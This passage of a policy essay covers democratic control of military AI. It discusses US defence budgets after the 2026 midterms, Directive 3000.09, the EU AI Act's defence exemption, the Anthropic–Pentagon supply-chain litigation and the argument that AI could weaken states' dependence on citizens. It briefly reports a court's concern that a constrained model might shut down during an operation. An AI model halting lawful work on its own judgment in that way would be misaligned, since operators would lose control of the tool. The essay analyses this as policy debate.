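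Expecting to lose the House made Republicans more afraid to vote for the bill, but it also gave them a reason to hurry. The Studies Centre noted that a Democratic House would be able to block reconciliation, so supporters of the funding wanted a bill passed before the midterms.

If Republicans had held back mainly because they feared voters in November, the bill should have become easier to pass after the election. Senate Republicans did become keener. Before the election they had "dramatically scaled back" their plan (Rainey, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, 2026), and afterwards they pledged every effort to pass a defence package. That fits the theory, but it is only a rough test because they were also about to lose power and would have hurried anyway.

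House Republicans still refused to pass the bill without spending cuts. Jodey Arrington, the outgoing chairman of the House Budget Committee, hadn't stood for re-election and no longer had to worry about voters. He accepted that the party had lost but said it still had "this window to do what we think is right", which to him meant cutting other spending first (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). In the Senate, Republicans could lose only three votes, and Rand Paul and Josh Hawley already opposed the bill. John Thune, the majority leader, said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*).

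The coming election probably made some Republicans more cautious, but concern about debt and the appropriators' defence of their powers would have caused trouble for the bill in any year. These obstacles had little to do with AI. Mesa's list of what the $350 billion would buy included munitions, missile defence and critical minerals but not the drones, which would have cost more than any of those items.

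The first change to an AI order after the election was an increase. On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), still under Republican control, published the bill that would give DAWG about $4 billion, whereas the other committees had approved $1 billion. The decision may pass to the new Congress, whose choice would be better evidence of the election's effect.

Smith's cap might not help much. The Senate bill comes to about $1,073 billion, so a $1 trillion limit on the same accounts would cut about $73 billion and still leave the Pentagon well above its 2026 base budget. DAWG's share would be 0.4% of the total. A committee that had to save money might even choose cheap drones over another destroyer.

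Elizabeth Warren and the other senators who asked what the Pentagon had ordered were in the minority and couldn't compel an answer. From January their party will have the votes to issue subpoenas. Giving it those votes may be the most useful thing voters did for control of AI, though few of them may have had that in mind. *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (Sampson, 2026) reports that Smith has called for closer scrutiny of the administration's military operations abroad, and a serious inquiry into those operations would probably have to examine the software used in them.

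### Why a new majority may buy much the same things

A legislator who closes a drone factory will hear complaints from its workers because, unlike most people affected by military AI, they know what they lost and whom to blame. In Ferejohn's model, if each group of voters judges a politician only by what it receives, she can satisfy the groups that are easiest to please and ignore everyone else. Voters keep control only if they judge her by a national result, but they can hardly measure national security.

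War can protect a government's AI orders even when the governing party does badly in elections. In the Reagan Institute's survey, 54% approved of the year's military action against Iran, but Republicans lost badly five months later. CFR's *Midterm elections are eight months away* gives two older examples. In 1898 President McKinley asked voters to elect a Republican Congress while his government negotiated peace with Spain. His party lost 37 House seats but kept control. Woodrow Wilson made a similar appeal for Democrats during the First World War, and in 1918 his party lost both chambers.

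A war increases demand for weapons because it uses them up and exposes shortages. In explaining its 2027 bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee cites the military operations of 2026 as evidence that munitions stocks are too small and that the Pentagon buys new technology too slowly. Even if a government loses an election partly because of a war, its successor may have more to buy.

The parties also agree more about rivals than their arguments suggest. In June, almost all Democrats on both armed services committees voted to cut $150 billion from the annual defence bill, which Responsible Statecraft calls unprecedented. The House version would still have left $990 billion of a $1.14 trillion total. In July, nearly every Senate Democrat voted against advancing the bill, and Jack Reed's stated reason was a war that Congress hadn't authorized. Democrats were objecting to the size of the budget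 and the president's use of force, not to competing with China in AI.

Past changes of party control also suggest caution in predicting an election's effect. After Democrats won the House in 2018, the retired general Arnold Punaro looked at defence budgets back to the 1950s and concluded that divided government affects total spending less than one would think (Harper, *Big Defense Budget Cuts Not a Given, History Shows*). But what the money buys can change a lot even when the total doesn't, so this history can't show whether Democrats will change the AI orders.

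Contracts slow down change. If the Pentagon signed a seven-year agreement in early 2027, it would run through the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants new multiyear contracts for nine kinds of missile and interceptor, and a later majority could cancel them only at a cost. Software is easier to replace in principle. The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic within months of its leaders deciding to. But more than 100,000 people use Maven, and a Congress that wanted to withdraw it would have to name a replacement.

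### What if voters want dominance?

If voters are well informed, pay attention and want their country to beat its rival, a government that answers to them will order AI for that purpose, and democratic control will have worked at every step. Some voters will want to beat the rival because they think only a superior force can keep them safe. Others may enjoy living in the strongest country, and there is no obvious reason not to count that enjoyment as part of their welfare.

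Two countries can't both be ahead. Suppose the voters of both states in the arms contest have λ = 0.5, meaning they count each unit the rival loses as half a unit gained. Both governments then spend 15, leaving each population with 105. By the voters' own measure, each side scores 105 minus half of 105, or 52.5. If neither had armed, each would have scored 120 minus 60, or 60. Voters who want the rival to lose therefore get less of what they want from the race than from mutual restraint.

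Voters would still be right to punish a government that disarmed alone. If the rival spent 15, its citizens would have 125 and the disarmed country's would have 100, a score of only 37.5 for the disarmed country. So elections can keep both governments in a race that both electorates would prefer to avoid. Mutual restraint stops helping only at λ = 1, when voters care as much about the rival's loss as about their own income, because every equal outcome then scores zero and no agreement could please both sides. Since 48% supported trading technology with China, many Americans probably have a λ some way below 1.

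What voters want also depends on what they believe about the rival, and they get much of that information from the government that wants to place the order. In the Gallup poll, support rose from a minority to a majority when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had autonomous weapons. Few citizens could check a claim that they did. Opposition candidates can exploit this too. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. Electoral competition can push a government to order more, because a challenger who says the country is falling behind risks less than one who says it already has enough.

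Most of the people a government uses this AI against can't vote in its elections. Jungherr and colleagues note reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, and that there were civilian casualties. American voters felt the war mainly through fuel prices. Many still cared about Iranians, and 57% told the Reagan Institute that it was extremely or very important to support the Iranian people's efforts to secure freedom. But that was the lowest figure for any of the seven aims listed, below keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

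People abroad can't vote in American elections, so an American legislator loses few votes if a targeting system makes more mistakes there, unless Americans learn of the mistakes and care. The safety of someone who lives near a target in Minab therefore depends on American voters' concern, or on rules that the people who order and run the system must follow regardless of votes.

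## Can law, courts or suppliers limit what an agency may order?

The Pentagon wrote the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, for itself in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive doesn't ban weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley before noon may have exercised enough judgment, even if she never sees the tank.

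The procedure is stricter than the standard. Lawyers must review the weapon, and testers must try it under realistic conditions. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development starts, and three must approve it before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official who signs before development is the under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, who is also one of the people pushing hardest for more AI.

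Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden salvo of missiles. For the rest, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver is therefore most likely during a war. Hegseth can also change the directive without a vote in Congress, and only has to tell the defence committees within 30 days of the change.

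The directive will probably change. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs an armed services subcommittee, said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive wasn't designed for. Michael agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The 2023 version was still in force then, and he expected future versions to change more often. His examples were machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Neither machine picks out people to kill, and hardly anyone would insist on a human decision about each mine. But a looser rule written for these easy cases could also cover a drone that picks out people to kill.

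### Europe's exemption

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. According to the Act's preamble, this is because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because international law is a better framework for regulating AI in war.

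Whether the Act applies depends largely on the word "exclusively". Software that finds targets for a French drone is outside the Act, but if the police later use it to follow a demonstration, the Act covers that use. The Act also covers a general chatbot bought by an army, because the chatbot has civilian customers too. The agency's tool for ranking intelligence reports would be outside the Act as long as it served only national security, and governments have considerable freedom to decide what counts as national security.

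Other law still applies to exempt systems. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine chose the target, and a 1977 treaty that binds every EU member requires states to check whether a new weapon is legal before they adopt it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects privacy even from intelligence agencies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated that right, partly because nobody independent of the government authorised it. The judges didn't forbid bulk interception, so a state with better safeguards could continue it. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court had gone further in one respect by ruling that the constitution protects foreigners abroad, who have no vote in Germany, from German surveillance.

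### Who can take an agency to court?

American judges can also stop unlawful surveillance, but only if someone can show that it harmed them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government was listening to them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later allowed another group of plaintiffs to show that the government had collected their phone records, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the bulk collection illegal. The residents whose names a ranking tool scores would be in the same position as the first group, unable to prove that it had been used on them.

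A supplier that loses government business can easily show harm. This is partly why the biggest court dispute of 2026 over military AI was about a company's contract rather than people who had been watched or shot at.

### What Anthropic refused to sell

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the case, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while those limits were in place. Anthropic couldn't see what users typed on Pentagon systems and had no technical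 way to enforce its terms there.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that a better model could in principle remove. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address", a problem that a better model would make worse. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

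Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic hadn't accepted by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let an enemy into military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. As Lin noted, threatening both is odd, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

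Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. As worded, the ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," although he had just described Anthropic as a "hostile" party in a memo. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

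### Two laws and two answers

As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, Hegseth had invoked two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The laws look similar, but small differences in their wording mattered a great deal.

| | Section 3252 (from a 2010 act) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
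| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage a product or "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Lin blocked the designation, 26 March | Three judges left it in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

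Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a risk. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that this left only the government's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

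The D.C. Circuit's majority was much more deferential. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of its reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that under the 2018 law a company can "manipulate" its product even with the best of intentions. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". The judges saw no link between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, which they agreed was protected speech. In their view, Hegseth had excluded the company because it rejected a contract term he thought essential. They also worried that overly constrained models might shut down and cause an operation to fail, which Katsas called a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Defense News'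 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The two courts disagree less about the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter the model the Pentagon is running, and Katsas wrote that it controls how the next one behaves. Both points are correct, but they apply to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, which would be an equally good reason to exclude OpenAI or Google. The usual way to deal with a black box is to test it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it for operations, though the 30-day deadline for new models won't make that testing easier.

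Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words near it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means something deceptive and subversive. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes is neither. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

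Lin's ruling also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, and it remained in effect after the D.C. decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). So other agencies may use Claude, and the boot maker can keep its email assistant, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors build for it.

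Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). They argue that the security grounds were a pretext, because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before it had produced any formal justification. They also point out that no other appeals court can hear such cases, so the ruling governs dealings with every defence contractor in the country. Many of the 17 served presidents of both parties, though the best known, such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, are Democrats.

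The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

The court's decision won't settle whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human approval, because nobody has asked the judges to rule on that. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. A complete victory for Anthropic would establish that a company can refuse such work without the government declaring it a threat, but the government could still give the work to another supplier.

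### Should a company have a say in how the army fights?

Hegseth argues that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't limit what an agency may order, and he has a good case as a matter of democratic principle. Voters can remove a president whose wars they dislike, but not the head of a supplier, such as Dario Amodei. If each supplier sets its own conditions, an army with eight suppliers may end up with eight policies on the use of force, none of which anybody voted for. The next company to set a limit might choose one the public hates, such as refusing to help defend an ally under missile attack.

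Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects on practical grounds to a vendor that takes the business but keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the tool will do for them. Michael says that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Such a call could take too long when a missile is in the air. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried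 to stop it.

It's also unclear how far the limit on autonomous warfare would have reached. Michael told senators that Anthropic's terms would get in the way of "directing interceptions". Shooting down missiles kills nobody, so a carefully written contract could presumably have allowed it. The two sides were exchanging drafts up to the last day and may have been close to agreeing on something like this.

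The simplest argument for the company is that sellers may refuse to sell. Pfizer announced in 2016 that it would stop its drugs from reaching American execution chambers. Executions were legal in many states, with the approval of courts and voters there, but that did not oblige a drug company to take part. A seller's freedom to refuse is also a modest power, because it covers only that firm's product and leaves the state free to seek another supplier.

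The argument that the law lags behind is more interesting, because it questions whether "lawful" is an adequate limit. American agencies have bought records of phones' locations from data brokers without a warrant, reasoning that anyone may buy them. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to work out from such records where one person sleeps, works and worships. Profiling a million people would take 500 analysts about a year, so no agency would bother. If a model could produce each profile for ten cents, the total cost would be $100,000. The cost of analysts' salaries used to protect people from such profiling, and the model would remove that protection without legislators changing the law or even considering whether to allow the practice.

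The word "lawful" limits autonomous weapons even less. No American statute forbids them, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 when it likes. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore lets the buyer set many of its own limits after the supplier has signed. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, as a defender of the Pentagon could argue, then Anthropic's clause against it was pointless, but the Pentagon would also have lost nothing by accepting it. The former officials complain that the department hasn't explained why it should be able to conduct such surveillance at all.

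The government has a better claim than Anthropic to make the decision, but neither has a very good claim to speak for the public. On the two points in dispute, Anthropic's position was closer to public opinion. In polls that spring, most people wanted a human to approve lethal force and opposed continuous tracking of citizens. But that agreement is a coincidence and may not last, since Anthropic answers to its owners and can change its terms next year. Hegseth invoked the American people, but he was enforcing his own January memo, and Congress had never voted on it.

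Congress could settle both questions with a short provision in the annual defence act. It would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and voters would know whom to blame. Contract negotiations are a strange place to decide whether the government may watch its citizens, and the provision would make that unnecessary.

### Does it matter if someone else will sell?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. Michael told senators that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had reviewed the "all lawful use" terms with their lawyers and accepted them. According to Vincent, he told reporters in September that the work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform, had moved to other models "months ago". He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had reason to describe the switch favourably, but if it had gone badly, there would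 probably have been complaints by then.

When an agency can choose among several suppliers, one company's refusal can't block a use. Suppose eight companies decide independently whether to accept a use, and each has an even chance of refusing. All eight will refuse once in 256 times. Even if each is 90% likely to refuse, the agency will find a willing seller 57% of the time. Real companies don't decide independently, and the supply-chain label pushes them all toward accepting. Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so the next firm's directors will want a very good reason to refuse.

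A supplier's refusal has more force when no competitor can match its product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was soon reported to be using it. The Cipher Brief describes news reports from about May that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally overruled the Pentagon's designation for the NSA's contract. The revised contract reportedly dropped "any lawful use" and restricted the processing of data on American citizens. If so, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, accepted a version of a limit that Hegseth had called an attempt to seize a veto over the military. It seems to have done so because it badly wanted the model.

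Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because a supplier can fall behind. Using several models is sensible for any buyer, and it also means that no single supplier will have that sort of leverage over the Pentagon again unless its model is far ahead of the others.

Even when competitors are willing to take the work, a supplier's refusal can delay the buyer, in this case by at least six months while it moves classified work, and make public what the buyer wanted. Very few Americans would have taken an interest in the Pentagon's terms for AI contracts if every company had quietly signed them. The reporting rules that Banks and Gillibrand have proposed wouldn't have revealed the demand for unrestricted use, because they cover only security incidents and faulty models.

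### Engineers who object

Employees have sometimes refused military work before their employers did. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which then used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter stating that Google shouldn't be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

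The protest succeeded in influencing Google but had very little effect on the Pentagon. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the platform the Pentagon uses today. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles.

Protests can work better when they come with evidence. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for months, and it dismissed several of them that August after a sit-in at its president's office. But in September it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. Microsoft said the newspaper had given it information it couldn't have obtained itself, because it had promised not to look at customers' data. Anthropic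 also couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude. A supplier that can't see how its product is used can write limits into a contract, but it will learn of a breach only if an insider reveals it.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also supported it, filing a brief in a personal capacity by 13 March 2026, four days after the company sued, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were backing a competitor against a customer their own employers wanted. Good AI engineers are scarce, and one who objects can find another job within weeks, so companies have a reason to listen. But engineers aren't representative of the public either, and companies can replace them with colleagues who don't mind the work. Both OpenAI and Google had signed up for the Pentagon's classified networks by May.

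## Would a state still serve its people if it no longer needed them?

An engineer who objects to military work has some influence over her employer because she is hard to replace. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens influence their governments in a similar way. A state needs people to pay taxes, keep the economy running, obey most laws without constant policing, and serve in the army and police. It therefore has good reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid angering too many of them at once, even if they can't vote.

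Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit tie may matter more than explicit ones such as elections, and that people overlook it because no state has ever gone without it. AI could end it by doing what citizens now do for the state, even if nobody intended that. A defence ministry may order drones only to keep up with a rival, and a police chief may buy cameras because he can't recruit enough officers, but each purchase leaves the state needing slightly fewer people.

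### Fewer taxpayers

About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. A government funded this way loses money if its workers fall ill or its children leave school unable to read.

If AI systems take over much of the work, companies will pay less in wages and more to whoever owns the AI. The government will run short at first, because it taxes wages more heavily than profits. If it then raises taxes on AI companies, its finances will recover, but it will gain more by approving a power plant for a data centre than by building a school. It might still build the school. Kulveit and colleagues argue only that the government would lose less by neglecting people, so it would have less reason to hold back if it wanted to save money or remove rights it finds inconvenient.

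Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value) and α is 0.4, roughly its current value, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If α rises to 0.9, the maximum falls to 9.5%. No government collects 46% of GDP from taxes on labour, so the size of the drop matters more than either number.

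### Fewer people who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the vote had been possible partly because citizens had stood in the way and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. A president who could send machines instead might not have met that reluctance.

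Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which security forces restrain a government. If it does too much harm to soldiers and police, or to their families and home towns, they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse a particular order, alone or as a unit. AI could weaken both restraints by doing the work of soldiers and police, and surveillance could help a government break up protests before anyone has to decide whether to shoot.

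The fewer people an order passes through, the less likely it is that someone will refuse it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a crackdown fails if any one of 20 commanders refuses, and that each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If drones reduce the number of commanders to five, that chance rises to about 59%, and with a single commander it is 90%.

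In practice, whether soldiers refuse an order depends partly on what they see others do, and a government can often find others to carry out the order. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led his troops.

The Pentagon's "intent-based tasking", in which one operator directs many drones, is meant for use against foreign enemies, but it would reduce a government's need for personnel just as much if used at home. A rule that requires human judgment, such as Directive 3000.09, is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because a single willing officer can satisfy it.

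A machine could also refuse orders if its maker had trained it to. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but buyers may not want software that does the same. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit's majority treated a model that might stop during an operation as a danger to the mission.

Even a highly automated force would need people to repair, supply and update it. A ruler can pay a few hundred technicians much better than 100,000 conscripts, which makes the technicians' loyalty easier to buy. But each technician would be harder to replace than a conscript, so a strike by a few of them could do more damage.

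### Does oil money make rulers less answerable?

No state has yet replaced its taxpayers with AI, and most of the evidence about revenue comes from oil. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, and considered three possible reasons:

- **The rentier effect.** The government keeps taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also buy loyalty and stop independent groups from forming.
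- **The repression effect.** Oil pays for larger armies and police forces.
- **The modernization effect.** The country gets richer without the education and skilled jobs that usually help people to organise.

Only the first of these is about the state's need for taxpayers, so even a strong link between oil and dictatorship would partly be evidence of the others.

Ross scored 113 states from 1971 to 1997 on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and compared each score with the state's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership, the state's earlier score and worldwide changes from year to year. His estimate implies that a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, whose fuel exports came to 46% of GDP, scored about 1.6 points lower than a similar state that exported none. Other minerals had a similar effect, and so did oil outside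 the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for all three explanations.

Some specialists doubted that taxes lead people to demand that governments account for the money. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that they ever had in the Middle East. Heavy taxation there had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of oil by comparing countries. Saudi Arabia and Sweden, for example, differ in many other lasting ways, and no list of controls can cover them all. One remedy is to compare each country with its own past, a method called fixed effects. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

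Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, around that objection. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected and that only eight might have been harmed.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Before then, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries did. Afterwards, countries with little or no oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. The ratio rose to five when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year were counted as oil producers. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that the count of 53 states lacked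 a comparison group. Oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but other states had moved much further towards democracy.

They say the break came because governments didn't receive most of the oil money until the 1970s, when almost every oil exporter in the developing world nationalised its industry. Before then, a few foreign companies, including the firms that became Exxon, BP and Shell, kept most of the profit. Most of the years since 1800 are also uninformative, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person until Mexico did in 1918.

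This account is persuasive because it explains why both earlier studies found what they did. But Ross was defending his own thesis, and much else changed around 1980, including the spread of democracy through Latin America and later eastern Europe. Something specific to the Middle East could also be mistaken for an effect of oil. One of Andersen and Ross's comparisons follows 11 countries that were already significant producers in 1960, and six of them are on the Persian Gulf. Their main result does, however, hold for any break year from 1982 to 1990.

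If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. Private owners now keep most of the profit from AI companies, as they did from oil companies in the 1950s. Very profitable AI companies could turn a country into a rentier state only if its government took a large share of the profit. The US government's stake in Intel and the Pentagon's planned investment fund are small steps toward taking such a share. Leaving the profits with the companies is also risky, because rich companies can lobby the government against the public's interests.

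### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual counterexample. In 1995 its fuel exports were about 13% of GDP, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, yet it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials and an attentive press, long before it found oil. The government put its oil income into a public fund, now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and kept taxing people heavily, so it depends on its citizens much more than it has to.

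Norway doesn't contradict Andersen and Ross, because they studied whether dictatorships become democracies. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites research by Masi and Ricciuti on whether democracies collapse. They found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Even so, being democratic beforehand doesn't guarantee protection. Venezuela held competitive elections for about 40 years after 1958, while oil revenue paid many of the state's bills, and its democracy still failed.

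The oil evidence is therefore more worrying for people in dictatorships than for voters in established democracies. It also concerns rulers who don't need their people's taxes but still need soldiers, clerks and teachers. Nobody knows how Norway's institutions would cope if the state no longer needed those workers either.

People can live well in a rentier state. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which has a similar resource income per person, it was still 109.

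The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare the two countries, argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, in the middle of a rebellion. He hardly needed Omanis' taxes, but he may have given them hospitals because he needed them to stay quiet. If so, AI surveillance could do more harm than AI revenue, because it would remove the fear of revolt that still gave rulers a reason to provide for their people.

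### Did mass armies win people the vote?

The military half of the argument goes back to the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which Kulveit and colleagues cite. European rulers were often at war and needed money and men from their subjects. The subjects resisted, so rulers bargained and accepted parliaments, courts and eventually public services in return.

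Bargaining was only one way to raise an army. Tilly also described rulers who relied mainly on force, as in Russia, where serfs spent up to 25 years in the army without gaining the vote. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most in the South couldn't vote until 1965. Soldiers seem to gain rights when the state needs them and they are also able to make trouble if it refuses to grant those rights.

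In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage examined the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible by letting governments move and feed huge numbers of men. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the nation in arms, made little difference to the share of people who served. In the late 20th century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made large armies less useful.

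Technology reduced the need for soldiers long before autonomous drones. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most European countries ended theirs after the Cold War. None of them took the vote away from people they no longer conscripted, and spending on pensions and health care kept growing. This is good evidence against a simple version of the dependence argument, in which rights disappear soon after the need for soldiers does.

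When governments stopped conscripting ordinary people, citizens may have lost an argument for taxing the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage found that governments taxed high incomes most heavily when they had also conscripted ordinary people. It seemed fair to take more money from the rich when poor families had to send their sons to war. The top US income tax rate was 94% at the end of the Second World War and is now 37%. Other changes could explain the fall, such as the ease of moving money abroad.

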